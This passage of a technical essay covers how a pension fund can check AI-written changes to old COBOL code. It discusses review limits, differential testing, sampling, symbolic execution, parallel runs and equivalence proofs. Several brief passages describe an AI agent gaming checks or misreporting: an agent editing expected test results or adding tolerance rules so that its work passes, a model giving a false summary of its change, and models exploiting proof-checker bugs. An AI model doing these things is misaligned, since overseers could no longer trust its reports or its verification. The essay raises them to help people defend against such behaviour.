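- An AI judge reads both versions, gives a score from 1 to 7 and explains it.
- Where possible, IBM compiles the Java and runs it.

The researchers illustrate this with one paragraph of code that writes a customer record. They planted three faults in its translation: it reached the customer number the wrong way, caught the wrong type of error, and set the wrong option for when the program stops abnormally. The rule-based checks found the first and third faults. The AI judge found only the second, and described the line containing the third as equivalent to the original. It also reported a problem that didn't exist, and gave the translation 5 out of 7, a score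 meaning that only minor corrections are needed.

Only the combination found everything. This illustrates independent errors well, but the example is a single paragraph that the researchers chose and edited themselves, and the paper gives no overall detection rate. The judge is also from a much older generation than today's models.

The pension paragraph shows where such checks can fail. If a Java translation left out scheme 47's exemption, the rule-based check would raise an alarm, because the COBOL reads SCHEME-CODE and the Java would not. But if the translation rounded the pre-1991 increases, it would still read and change the same fields, so the check would pass it. The fund would then notice the error only if the AI judge caught it or a test included a member affected by the rounding.

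The layers also share some information. IBM's software first maps each COBOL field to its Java counterpart, then gives that map to both the translating model and the rule-based checker. If the map mixed up two amounts, the model could repeat the error in its translation and the checker could miss it. An operator that wants independent checks should therefore examine their inputs as well as their methods.

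IBM's method still needs experts. They scored a sample of translations and explained their scores, and IBM adjusted the judge's instructions to match. IBM also tested whether the judge could correctly rank sets of three translations of deliberately decreasing quality. An operator without COBOL experts could reuse a judge that IBM had already calibrated and make its own worsened translations to test it, but the operator couldn't tell whether the judge was assessing the fund's peculiar rules correctly.

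At the time, IBM rarely got as far as running whole translated programs. Froimovich and colleagues explain that if each of 10 paragraphs has a 90% chance of being right, the whole program is right only about a third of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but the calculation still applies to a reviewer who approves a large change one paragraph at a time and feels fairly confident about each.

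### What a less knowledgeable reviewer can still do

The fund's reviewer can start by asking why the model rewrote the paragraph. If the task was to replace this year's 2.5% increase with next year's 3.1%, the old paragraph needs only two edits, from 0.025 to 0.031 and from 1.025 to 1.031. Someone who knows very little COBOL can check both, and can search the other programs for the old numbers in case the one that prints members' letters has its own copy of the rate. The tidier version may be worth having, but the fund can consider it separately, or decide that the improvement doesn't justify uncertainty over a penny.

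A reviewer can check whether a change stays within the request without understanding the whole program. A change to the yearly rate, for example, shouldn't need to touch the rules on start dates. If it does, the reviewer can ask for an explanation or send it back without knowing whether the extra edit is correct.

Limiting the size of changes also makes the remaining review more effective. One reviewer told Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI", meaning they relied on automatic tests for large changes. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change covered more directories, and when they had done more reviews in the past. These are correlations, but they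 agree with the experiment on complex code.

A model can produce changes faster than people can read them, so the fund needs a firm limit on them, and reviewers need permission to enforce it. Counting lines isn't enough. Widening NEW-AMOUNT, for example, takes one edit to a copybook but can break other programs that read the file. A better limit would also count the programs and files that a change affects, which ordinary software can list. Reviewers should also be wary of a large rewrite that arrives as 50 small changes, because each may look harmless while together they change something important.

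Finally, a reviewer can insist on evidence that doesn't depend on their own understanding. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% of practitioners said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. That is sensible for people who know which cases are critical. Since the fund's reviewer doesn't, they would do better to ask the model for specific members whose payments might differ between the old and new versions, and then have someone run both versions for those members.

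For the rewrite at the start of this section, one test case is enough, a pre-1991 member with £400.30 in PART-B. If the two payments differ, the model's summary is false, and the reviewer can reject the change without deciding whether rounding would be fairer. If the submission doesn't include such a case for each branch of the paragraph, the reviewer can refuse it for that reason alone.

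## How can a change be tested when the old behaviour is the only specification?

A specification is a statement of what a program is supposed to do, separate from the program itself, and testers normally take their expected results from it. The pension fund has no specification for its monthly job, so the best standard available is what the job does now. A single pre-1991 member can expose the rounding error in the model's rewrite, but only if somebody already suspects the rounding. To find differences that nobody suspects, the fund needs a more systematic procedure:

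1. Capture the inputs and outputs of real runs.
2. Isolate the job from the current date and from outside services, so that it can run again under the same conditions.
3. Write characterisation tests, which record what the program does now, right or wrong.
4. Run differential tests, which give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare their outputs.
5. Classify every difference by its cause.
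6. Carry out a parallel run, in which both versions process live work but only one takes effect.

### Recording what the old program does

To capture a run, staff save everything the job reads and writes. The pension job's inputs include the member file, any tables of scheme rules and the settings in the JCL. Its outputs include the payment file, the printed totals and any changes to stored records. Staff have to copy the stored records before the run, because the job may overwrite them.

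Real records contain names and bank details, which the fund may want to replace before using the records in tests. It should leave every field that affects a payment unchanged, because tidying those fields could remove oddities that the tests need, such as the zeros in place of start dates.

If the job reads today's date, the same inputs can produce different payments in April and May, so the test has to supply a fixed date. It also has to replace databases and other companies' systems with stand-ins that return prepared responses. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough way of doing this at American Express. Each test consists of starting values and an ordered list of responses from outside services. The median test involved 244 exchanges with those services.

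Ferenczi and colleagues also reran the old program on each test and kept only the tests on which it behaved the same way again. The fund should do this too. If two runs of the old program on identical inputs give different results, something in the set-up is still uncontrolled, and a comparison with the new version would mean little.

A characterisation test stores an input together with the output the old program gave for it. The fund might store a scheme 47 member whose £1,234.56 does not change, and a member with zeros for a start date who gets the increase only on PART-B. The second result may well be a mistake, but the test records it anyway, to show when behaviour changes. The tests remain useful after the fund switches off the old program.

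### Comparing the versions and classifying differences

Differential tests need both versions running, but they can cover far more cases because nobody has to write down the expected results. They should compare more than the payments, because a new version could pay everybody correctly this month and still fail to update a record that next month's run depends on. Ferenczi and colleagues compared the requests each version made to outside services, the order in which it first entered each paragraph, the final contents of its output files and the values it left in memory.

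Sometimes the outputs need converting before anyone can compare them. *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (De Marco, Iancu and Asinofsky, 2018) describes how the New York Times moved a home-delivery system that had run since 1979 from COBOL to Java, and its data from mainframe files to a relational database. After a move like that, even correct data will be stored in a different form. Sorting can change too, because IBM mainframes usually put letters before digits and most other computers do the reverse. A report in a different order may be harmless, unless another program relies on the order.

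The fund therefore has to find out why each difference occurs before it decides what to do.

| Example of a difference | Cause | What the fund should do |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-1991 member gets a penny more | The new version rounds where the old one cuts off | Correct the new version |
| An amount starts with a space instead of a zero | Formatting | Accept it only if every program that reads the file can handle it |
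| Two reports show different dates | One version used the real date instead of the test date | Correct the test set-up and run both versions again |
| A member with no start date gets the full increase | The new version has "fixed" a possible old mistake | Restore the old behaviour and investigate the mistake separately |
| Most members get 3.1% instead of 2.5% | The fund asked for this | Check the amounts against a separate calculation |

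Test set-ups go wrong fairly often. Of the 69 lasting repairs that Ferenczi and colleagues listed, 61 were to the Java version and eight were to the test set-up. They filtered the list afterwards, so it doesn't give a reliable rate of test set-up faults.

One fault can cause millions of differences, so staff should group them by size, scheme and start date, explain one example from each group, and check that the explanation accounts for the rest of the group. They should be wary of rules that ignore small differences. A rule that ignored anything up to a penny would shorten the list a lot but also hide the rounding error.

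### How many records are enough?

Imagine a simpler pension job that uses one formula for everybody. The old code cuts off fractions of a penny and the new code rounds them. A pension of £1,234.60 raised by 2.5% comes to £1,265.465, so the old version pays £1,265.46 and the new one pays £1,265.47.

If the amounts are evenly spread, the fraction is at least half a penny for half of the members. The new version would then pay 2.5 million members a penny too much, which costs the fund £25,000 a month. A random sample of just ten payments would fail to reveal this only about once in 1,000 tries (0.5<sup>10</sup>).

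Testing a single hand-picked payment is riskier. Some software rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, which would also turn £1,265.465 into £1,265.46. A tester who tried only this payment would wrongly conclude that such a version matched the old one. A pension of £1,234.70 would show the difference, because £1,265.5675 becomes £1,265.56 if the program cuts off the fraction and £1,265.57 under either kind of rounding.

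In the fund's actual job, the error affects only the pre-1991 members. If there are 20,000 of them, about 10,000 payments, or one in 500, would differ. A random sample of 1,000 payments would miss the error about 14% of the time.

Larger samples help, but they can still miss rare differences. Suppose the fund compares 100,000 randomly chosen records and finds no differences. If the true share of differing payments is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>100,000</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 100,000. That rate is the 95% upper bound on *p*, and among 5 million monthly payments it would mean 150 wrong payments a month.

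A special case that affects one record in 2 million has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the sample. Two or three members of the fund might depend on it, and the fund would learn almost nothing about them from a clean result.

A stratified sample reduces this problem by dividing the records into groups and testing some from each. The fund could make a group for every scheme code, for start dates just before and just after 1 April 1991, for missing dates and for very large and very small pensions. If scheme 47 has 40 members, a random sample of 100,000 would miss all of them about 45% of the time, whereas a stratified sample could include all 40. A parser can suggest groups by listing every value the code tests for. But records can differ in ways that neither the staff nor the parser has identified.

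For a batch job, it may be easier to run both versions on all 5 million records and have software compare the two complete payment files. This full replay removes the sampling uncertainty for the month it covers. People who check results by hand still have to work with samples.

A full replay of June can still miss a lot. If the fund applies the yearly increase in its April run, June's replay may never reach the increase paragraph. It may also miss year-end processing and the handling of 29 February. The fund should replay at least a full year, including every special run, and then set the test date to a leap day and to each of the next few year-ends.

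Even then, some combinations of data will occur for the first time next year. Covering every possible input would take a mathematical proof.

### Generating tests for rarely used code

Symbolic execution can find tests for rare cases by analysing the code itself. A tool treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which conditions they have to meet for the program to take each path. If *s* is the scheme code and *d* is the start date, the increase paragraph has three paths:

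- *s* = 47, no increase
- *s* ≠ 47 and *d* < 19910401, increase on PART-B only
- *s* ≠ 47 and *d* ≥ 19910401, increase on the full amount

A program called a constraint solver then finds values that satisfy each set of conditions, such as scheme 12 with a date of 0 for the second path. Running the old program on those values gives the expected output. The tool finds scheme 47 at once, no matter how few members the scheme has. The tester can also add conditions, such as requiring the increase on PART-B to include a fraction of at least half a penny, so that rounding the fraction and dropping it would give different results.

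Testing every path is difficult because the number of paths grows very quickly. Twenty independent IF statements in a row create more than a million paths (2<sup>20</sup>). Tools therefore often aim for branch coverage, which requires each IF to go both ways at least once, but not in every combination. This takes far fewer tests, but it can miss a fault that appears only when two unusual conditions occur together.

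IBM uses this method to check AI translations from COBOL to Java. *Automated Validation of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Kumar, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents the design, and *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) adds details and results. The tool generates inputs for one COBOL paragraph at a time and runs the paragraph on a mainframe under a debugger. Wherever the program would contact a database or another service, the debugger pauses it and inserts a prepared answer. The tool then turns the recorded outputs into tests for the Java version, which use equivalent stand-ins for those services.

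The tool covered every branch in 92.8% of 94,524 paragraphs from a collection IBM uses to test its COBOL compiler. Most of those paragraphs have only one path, which makes them easy to cover. A harder trial used 51 paragraphs with at least two paths each, taken from two IBM demonstration applications. The tool covered every branch in 43 of them (84%).

Hans and colleagues give results for the Java versions of only ten COBOL paragraphs. Nine passed all their tests. The tenth failed because the COBOL repeated a step until a field contained Y, while the Java repeated it only as long as the field contained N. The two versions agree if the field always holds one of those letters, but the COBOL doesn't guarantee that. To test the case where the field didn't contain Y, the tool could choose any other value. A person writing tests by hand would probably have tried only Y and N and missed the difference.

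For four programs, checking a translation took 20 to 55 minutes by hand and 8 to 10 minutes with the tool. However, the tool could not properly test code that reacts to particular database error codes, because the Java version handled all database errors in the same general way.

### SEDCoT

Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SEDCoT*, tested whether symbolic execution also helps a model correct its own translations. They used 319 small COBOL programs, with a median of 32 lines, and had four language models translate them into C. The method works as follows:

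1. The model translates the program and fixes any errors that stop the C version from compiling.
2. GnuCOBOL, the free compiler, converts the original into C by fixed rules. The result is faithful but almost unreadable, and its only purpose is to let an existing symbolic execution tool generate inputs. The model proposes more inputs.
3. The original program runs on all the inputs to produce the expected outputs.
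4. The model gets two attempts to repair its translation, using the tests that failed.
5. Software shortens each input that still causes a failure to the smallest one that does so, a technique called delta debugging. The model then makes a final attempt.

Entin and colleagues scored the translations on about 500 separate tests per program. The models' unaided translations passed 29–39% of the tests on average. The best earlier method for each model reached 44–53% and the full method reached 58–72%, but no translation passed all its tests.

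All four models were small and are now well out of date, so current ones would produce a much better first translation. The tests were also unusually harsh, since many contained unprintable characters or the wrong type of data, which would be rare in a payment file. The relative benefits of the steps are therefore more informative than the pass rates.

Delta debugging helped every model, and without it the pass rates were 48–59%. It often reduced a failing input to an empty string, which pointed to a specific misunderstanding. GnuCOBOL automatically gives a program's variables starting values, while the model-written C code sometimes left them unset. A pension record with a blank field could expose the same kind of error.

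### High coverage, missed faults

Ferenczi and colleagues worked at a scale closer to the pension fund's, on a COBOL program of 33,429 lines. AI agents proposed the tests, often by finding values that triggered a branch in one COBOL paragraph and then working backwards to inputs that would make the whole program reach that branch. A test counted only if the whole program, run from the beginning, behaved the same way twice. Running the whole program rules out values that a tool might choose when testing a paragraph by itself but that the rest of the program would never allow.

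The final suite had 849 tests, which reached 95.7% of the COBOL program's paragraphs and 78.1% of its branches. The first 50 tests had already reached 47.8% of the branches, so each later test added much less on average. After the repairs, the Java version agreed with the COBOL on all 849 tests, and running the suite took about 12 minutes.

The 849 matches out of 849 don't prove that the translation was right, though an approver could easily think they do. Ferenczi and colleagues planted 450 faults in the Java version, one at a time, and reran the tests, which caught only 47.6% of them. Some of the missed faults were in code that no test reached, but many were in code that the tests did reach.

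| Planted fault | Faults in code the tests reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a step that writes a record | 43 | 100% |
| Deleted a call to another paragraph | 40 | 100% |
| Reversed a condition | 42 | 93% |
| Changed a comparison, such as < to ≤ | 43 | 51% |
| Swapped AND and OR | 45 | 29% |
| Changed the sign of a packed decimal | 37 | 16% |
| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0% |

The tests usually detected a missing step but often missed a slightly wrong calculation. Ferenczi and colleagues examined 32 of the missed faults. Six made no difference to the program's behaviour, and the other 26 could only be detected with inputs that none of the relevant tests contained. For example, if PART-B is £400.00 in every test, the line that cuts off fractions will run but never have a fraction to cut off.

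This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which almost any ten payments reveal a rounding error, because the data are different. Ferenczi and colleagues used no customer records and generated their inputs from the program's data definitions, whereas real pensions come in many uneven amounts. Generated inputs reach rare code, while real records exercise the arithmetic in common code. For rare code that does arithmetic, like the pre-1991 branch, the fund should add test amounts on either side of a rounding boundary.

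In Lingamneni's earlier work at the same company, six methods of searching for inputs all stopped at nearly the same coverage, because the test inputs couldn't set up the conditions needed to reach the remaining paragraphs. An AI agent then made identical changes to both versions to force them into those paragraphs. On the largest of the three programs, this raised the number of paragraphs reached from 110 to 135 out of 142. Forcing a path can show that the two versions behave the same way on it, but not that real data could ever lead there.

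Both projects used a version of the COBOL that ran on ordinary computers for their comparisons, and it may not behave exactly like the mainframe original. Ferenczi and colleagues also kept only runs that ended normally. The fund would need separate tests for failures, such as stopping both versions after 3 million payments and checking that each resumes without paying anyone twice.

### Mistral's Fortran project

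In September 2026, the French AI company Mistral described how it had translated 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 into C++ for a European energy operator. The program simulates an underground reservoir. It had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and comments in the code.

If only the final results of such a program are compared, a wrong result doesn't show which of many steps went wrong, and two errors can cancel each other out. Mistral therefore first added code to the Fortran program to save its values at intermediate points, which the operator's reservoir engineers had helped to choose. The C++ tests loaded these values as checkpoints. In Mistral's example, the Fortran program gave a gas density of 42.71834 at one point, so the C++ version had to give the same number there.

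Agents also documented the old program. Mistral used a parser to draw a tree of which routines called which, then set more than a hundred agents to work from the smallest routines upwards. Another agent regularly reviewed their proposals.

It took three attempts to find a good way of dividing the translation between the agents and people:

- **One agent for each routine, working alone.** After a week the result worked, but it kept the old structure, with the same shared global data and jumps between lines. The operator would have had a legacy program in a newer language.
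- **A team of agents for each module.** A planner, a coder, a tester and a quality reviewer produced much better code, but they sometimes got stuck on a bug and nobody was available to help.
- **A person running a team of agents.** The person took a coder, a tester and a reviewer through the program one module at a time and stepped in when they stalled. Mistral settled on this.

The better code was harder to check, because it no longer corresponded to the Fortran line by line, which made the checkpoints more important.

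Mistral is reporting on its own project and sells the tools it used, so its account deserves some caution. The conditions were also favourable, because the old program could still run and the operator had engineers who knew which intermediate values mattered. The pension fund could save intermediate values just as easily, but nobody there could say which ones the accounts depend on, so the fund would have to save as many as possible and compare them all.

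*Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting* (Hanawa, 2026) describes an independent project that used much the same method. An AI agent adapted a Fortran weather program of more than 250,000 lines to run on graphics processors. The agent saved values from a simulation of a real typhoon and compared them, element by element, with the results of 162 adapted sections of code.

Five sections showed discrepancies because the processors handle decimal fractions and built-in mathematical functions differently. In some cases a tiny difference pushed a value across a threshold, so the program took a different branch. Operators of scientific code therefore can't always demand identical digits, but a generous tolerance could hide a real fault. Somebody who understands the science has to decide which small differences matter. Hanawa passed the discrepancies back to the program's developers.

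### When the old output is not the right answer

A test oracle is whatever testers use to determine the correct result. When the old program is the oracle, matching output shows that the new version is compatible with it, not that either version is correct. Lingamneni makes this point about the American Express method, which deliberately preserves the old program's bugs.

Other parts of the system may depend on the old program's mistakes. Lingamneni calls behaviour "broken-as-usual" when it never matched the original design but has become part of how the system works. If the fund's accounts balance only because the program cuts off fractions of a penny, correcting the rounding could stop them balancing. It is safer to reproduce the old behaviour exactly, confirm the match, and then correct mistakes one at a time, so that the cause of any new problem is obvious.

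An intended change poses a different problem because it has no old output to match. Suppose the fund wants to use the model's tidier paragraph and also needs to raise next year's rate from 2.5% to 3.1%. If it does both at once, nearly every payment will differ, and an accidental change will be hard to spot among millions of intended ones. The fund should first test the new paragraph with the old rate, when all 5 million payments should match. It can then change the rate, and any new differences will come from that edit.

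The new amounts still need checking, and one way is to calculate a few by hand from the pension rules. A member on £1,234.56 should get £1,272.83. A pre-1991 member on the same pension, with £400.30 in PART-B, should get £1,246.96 if the program still cuts off fractions of a penny.

Another way is metamorphic testing, which checks relationships between outputs when nobody knows the correct output. Scheme 47's payments should stay the same. For everyone else, the increase should be 1.24 times (3.1 / 2.5) what it would have been at 2.5%, to within two pence. Two members whose records differ only in their names should get the same amount. Software can check rules like these for every member. But as Ferenczi and colleagues point out, the method finds only violations of the relationships that somebody chose to check.

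For a completely new type of pension, there is even less old behaviour to compare with. The fund would have to write a specification for it, with worked examples from people who know the pension rules.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the change

A model can write hundreds of tests in minutes, but they may miss errors in code that the same model changed. Suppose it misreads the old program as rounding everybody's increase. It then writes a new version that does so and a test that expects £1,244.57 for the pre-1991 member with £400.30 in PART-B. The test passes because the code and the expected result contain the same mistake.

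Taking every expected result from a run of the old program prevents this, because the old program would give £1,244.56 and the test would fail. The misunderstanding can still affect the choice of inputs. A model that misses the difference between cutting off and rounding may test £400.00, where the two versions agree, instead of £400.30, which would reveal the error.

Entin and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of test inputs matters a lot. The expected outputs always came from the original program, so only the inputs varied. The final translations passed 49–55% of the separate tests when the models made repairs using inputs they had proposed themselves, and 59–66% when the inputs came from symbolic execution.

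The models' own inputs had reached slightly more of the code, so choosing by coverage would have meant picking the wrong set. Entin and colleagues attribute the difference to edge cases that the models missed. Part of symbolic execution's advantage may come from the harsh scoring tests, which resembled the odd inputs it tends to produce. The study also doesn't show whether the models missed those cases because of a shared misunderstanding or a general preference for ordinary examples. Either would leave the fund with tests that avoid the cases most likely to fail.

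The fund can still use the model's tests, as long as they aren't the only ones. Real records and symbolic execution provide inputs that don't depend on the model's interpretation of the program. A second model might help too, although its interpretation could rest on the same assumptions.

The fund should also stop the model from changing the standard used to judge its work. An agent trying to pass a test could edit the expected result or add a rule that ignores small differences. At American Express, agents proposed tests and repairs, but a fixed program compared the two versions. A researcher reviewed any repair to the test equipment and accepted it only after all the tests had passed their checks again.

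### The parallel run

Once the fund has explained every difference in its tests, it can run the new version alongside the old one on live work. Each month, both versions process the current member file. The old version's payments go to the bank, while the new version writes its payments to a file that nobody sends. Staff compare the two sets of payments, preferably before the payment date, in case a difference is due to a fault in the old version's run.

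This adds several things that a replay leaves out. The data are new, so they may include combinations that never occurred in the captured months. The new version has to finish on time with a full workload and use real databases instead of stand-ins. Staff also get practice in running it while mistakes do little harm. The fund must make sure that the new version can't send letters, update shared records or trigger payments of its own.

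If each version keeps its own stored records, a penny's difference in April may reappear in every later month and make new errors harder to see. Resetting the new version's records to match the old version's each month avoids this, but it also hides errors that build up slowly. The fund could run two copies of the new version and reset the records in only one.

Three months without a mismatch are weaker evidence than 15 million matching payments might suggest, because some faults affect a whole run, such as an error that appears only when the payment date falls on a weekend. If such a fault has an independent one-in-four chance of occurring each month, three monthly runs would miss it 42% of the time (0.75<sup>3</sup>). A parallel run from June to August can't catch a fault in the April increase or the year-end processing. If the fund can't wait for those dates, it has to rely on replays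 with a changed date.

The parallel run also can't show how the bank's software will handle the new file, because the bank receives only the old one. This hardly matters if the two files are identical byte for byte, but if they differ at all, even in formatting that looks harmless, the fund will need a test service at the bank or a small live release that it can reverse.

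## What can a mathematical proof show about a change to such a system?

An equivalence proof is a machine-checked argument that two programs give the same output for every input within stated limits, so it covers even the combinations of data that a full year's replay would miss.

### How an equivalence proof works

Trying every input would take too long. Two seven-digit amounts alone have 100 trillion combinations, or about three years' work at a million a second. A proof tool instead treats the inputs as unknowns, as symbolic execution does when it generates tests:

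1. The tool models both programs, by writing each one's output as a formula in terms of its inputs.
2. Somebody states which inputs are allowed, such as amounts of up to seven digits.
3. The tool asks a constraint solver for an allowed input on which the two outputs differ.
4. If the solver finds one, that input is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the programs are equivalent within the stated limits. The solver may also run out of time, which settles nothing.

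Take the simplified pension job in which everybody gets 2.5% more, and let *a* be a pension in whole pence. The increase is *a*/40 pence. The old version cuts off fractions of a penny and the new one rounds them, so

old(*a*) = *a* + ⌊*a*/40⌋

new(*a*) = *a* + ⌊(*a* + 20)/40⌋

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean cutting off any fraction. Adding 20 before dividing by 40 adds half a penny, which turns cutting off into rounding. The allowed values of *a* run from 1 to 9,756,097, because a larger pension would no longer fit into seven digits after the increase.

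The smallest counterexample is a pension of 20 pence. The exact result is 20.5 pence, which the old version turns into 20 and the new one into 21. If somebody narrows the limits to pensions from 1 to 19 pence, the solver finds no counterexample, which proves that the two versions are equivalent within those limits. The proof is valid but useless to the fund, because nobody has a pension that small.

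For the fund's actual paragraph, the solver might return a member of scheme 12 with a start date in 1985 and 20 pence in PART-B. Staff can run both versions on that member and see the difference, so they don't have to trust the solver.

*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes a system that translates COBOL into Python and checks the translation with Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. In its income tax example, the COBOL applies a 24% rate to incomes up to and including $191,950, and a deliberately faulty Python version uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Tests with incomes of $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 would all pass, but the solver returns an income of exactly $191,950, for which the COBOL calculates a tax of $46,068 and the Python $61,424.

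### Checking a proof that no person could have found

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a fairly small program can check one by confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule. Rocq and Lean, two widely used proof assistants, work this way. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes up an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

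The main attraction of a proof, for an approver who knows less than the model, is that they can accept a claim about the code without understanding how the model wrote the code or found the proof. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of the programs the agents write. A reviewer can try to fill that gap by studying the code, but reviewers usually have limited success.

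*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) shows how well this can work, using 519 C programs that language models had translated into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. Its method, translation validation, checks each translation separately instead of proving that the translator always works. Nobody can prove that about a language model, because it doesn't follow a procedure that anyone could verify.

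C and Rust store the same data differently, so the researchers compile both versions into LLVM IR, an intermediate form that compilers produce on the way to machine code. They proved in advance the parts of the argument common to all programs. AI agents then write the part specific to each program, and Rocq checks it. The agents proved 486 of the translations correct and showed that three were wrong by finding counterexamples that two earlier tools had missed. The other 30 have neither a proof nor a counterexample. Validating a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average.

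A bare "no counterexample" from a solver is slightly weaker evidence than a proof with every step written out, because a solver is a large program that could be wrong. Blain's system therefore saves each question in a standard format, so that anyone can check it with a different solver. It also records a digital fingerprint of both programs. The fund should require something similar and run the checker itself on the exact version it plans to release, since someone could easily attach a valid proof about an earlier version by mistake.

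Proof checkers can have faults too. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a model exploited a bug in the checker. But a checker is one small program that thousands of projects can share and examine, and a worried fund can run its proofs through a second one.

### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries

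Until recently, proofs took too much work for nearly everyone. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (an operating system core kept as small as possible). Its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

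Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. They had Claude prove that 123 open-source libraries, in compiled form, have certain security properties. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to make programs crash by feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about every input for Claude to prove.

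EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points, the program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. During the few weeks of work, Claude also patched bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to a corrected version rather than the one people had been using.

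*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that would take a person more than five years to read at one line a second, day and night. Rocq's kernel, the small part of the software that does the checking, checked the proofs instead.

The speed is remarkable, but the comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look stronger than it is, because never crashing is a much weaker property than doing everything the specification requires. A pension job could overpay all 5 million members without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults like this, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

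The project did go further in places. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which compresses data, conforms to the published standard. In a separate project described on kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built and proved a new version of zlib by themselves. Both efforts had a public description of what the code should do.

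### What people still have to understand

The approver doesn't have to read the proof but does have to read the statement it proves. Keles complains that the label "formally verified software" is meaningless unless it specifies which properties were verified. In 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the correctness of all the core chips in SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran properly. Gunton later reviewed the work and found that it had established strong properties for certain parts of the system, and described both known limitations and recently discovered gaps.

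A translated program can be proved correct and still behave differently from the original. Kim and colleagues prove that the Rust program can do only what the C program could do. But the C language leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as dividing by zero, and where the old program does one of these, the proof allows the new program to do anything. That is reasonable for a compiler, but less so for an operator whose other systems may have come to rely on what the old program did in those cases.

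The input limits need as much attention. Suppose the proof for the pension job assumes that every record has a valid start date. It then doesn't cover members with zeros in that field. But ordinary software can check all 5 million records each month and list those that break any of the proof's assumptions, so the fund can know exactly which members' payments the proof doesn't cover.

The model of how the program runs is harder to check. Blain's system treats amounts as exact fractions of unlimited size, so it doesn't represent rounding or the digits that COBOL drops when it stores a result. A tool with this model would prove the fund's rewrite equivalent to the old paragraph, because both use the same formula for pre-1991 members, OLD-AMOUNT + PART-B × 0.025, and differ only in rounding. The proof would be valid, but about half of those members would still get the wrong payment.

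Blain tested how often this happens by running proved programs with the GnuCOBOL compiler. Of 49 programs by other people that could run from start to finish, 24 gave a result that disagreed with the proof about at least one variable, mostly because of dropped digits. In 13 of the 49, the proof matched the real COBOL but the Python file didn't, because it started with an empty function when run. Blain did this test in August 2026 on an earlier version of the system and hasn't repeated it since. The results are still a strong reason to run ordinary tests on a program that already has a proof.

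One way to shrink the model is to prove properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did, so that compiler mistakes no longer matter. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, does the same for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip adds that a single model then works for programs written in many languages. Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because someone still has to model the processor and Linux correctly. OpenNET lists what the Anthropic proofs leave out, including programs that do several things at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware.

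For the pension job, the model would also have to include the database and the mainframe's file handling. If the model assumes that every write succeeds, the proof can show that both versions pay the same amounts in a normal run. But because no run fails in that model, the proof can't show that the new version would restart correctly after failing at payment 3 million.

### Three different goals

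A proof can serve quite different purposes, depending on what the fund wants to know.

| Goal | Example for the pension fund | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Both versions write identical output for every allowed record | The old program |
| Only a named behaviour changed | Output is identical unless the start date is missing, in which case the member gets the increase on the full amount | The old program and a short description of the change |
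| The new behaviour is right | Every member gets the increase they are entitled to | A specification |

When code is translated into another language or rewritten to be tidier, the goal can be to prove that its behavior hasn't changed. Nobody has to know why scheme 47 gets no increase, because the new version only has to treat it as the old one did. This goal best suits an operator that has lost its experts.

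Stating that only a named behaviour changed is harder than it looks. In the table's example, a solver would return a counterexample: a member of scheme 47 who has no start date and should presumably still get nothing extra. The fund would have to add that exception to its statement or decide that it wants a different result. The statement would also have to cover the printed totals, which change whenever a payment does. Working through these cases is useful because it makes the people asking for the change settle questions they hadn't thought of. Each counterexample is an individual member, so someone in the pensions office can discuss it without reading any COBOL.

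Next year's rate increase from 2.5% to 3.1% affects nearly every payment, but the fund can still prove that, with the rate set back to 2.5%, the new version would give the same output as the old one for every record. To approve the change, a reviewer only has to understand that statement and check that the new rate is 3.1%.

To prove that the new behaviour is right, the fund needs a specification, and the only one it has may be the code. A model could write a specification from the code, but it would include the exemption for scheme 47. If a programmer meant the exemption to last only a few months, the proof would confirm the mistake. A model working from the pension regulations would probably leave the exemption out. The proof would then fail, which would at least draw attention to the exemption, but a solver can't find the missing contract.

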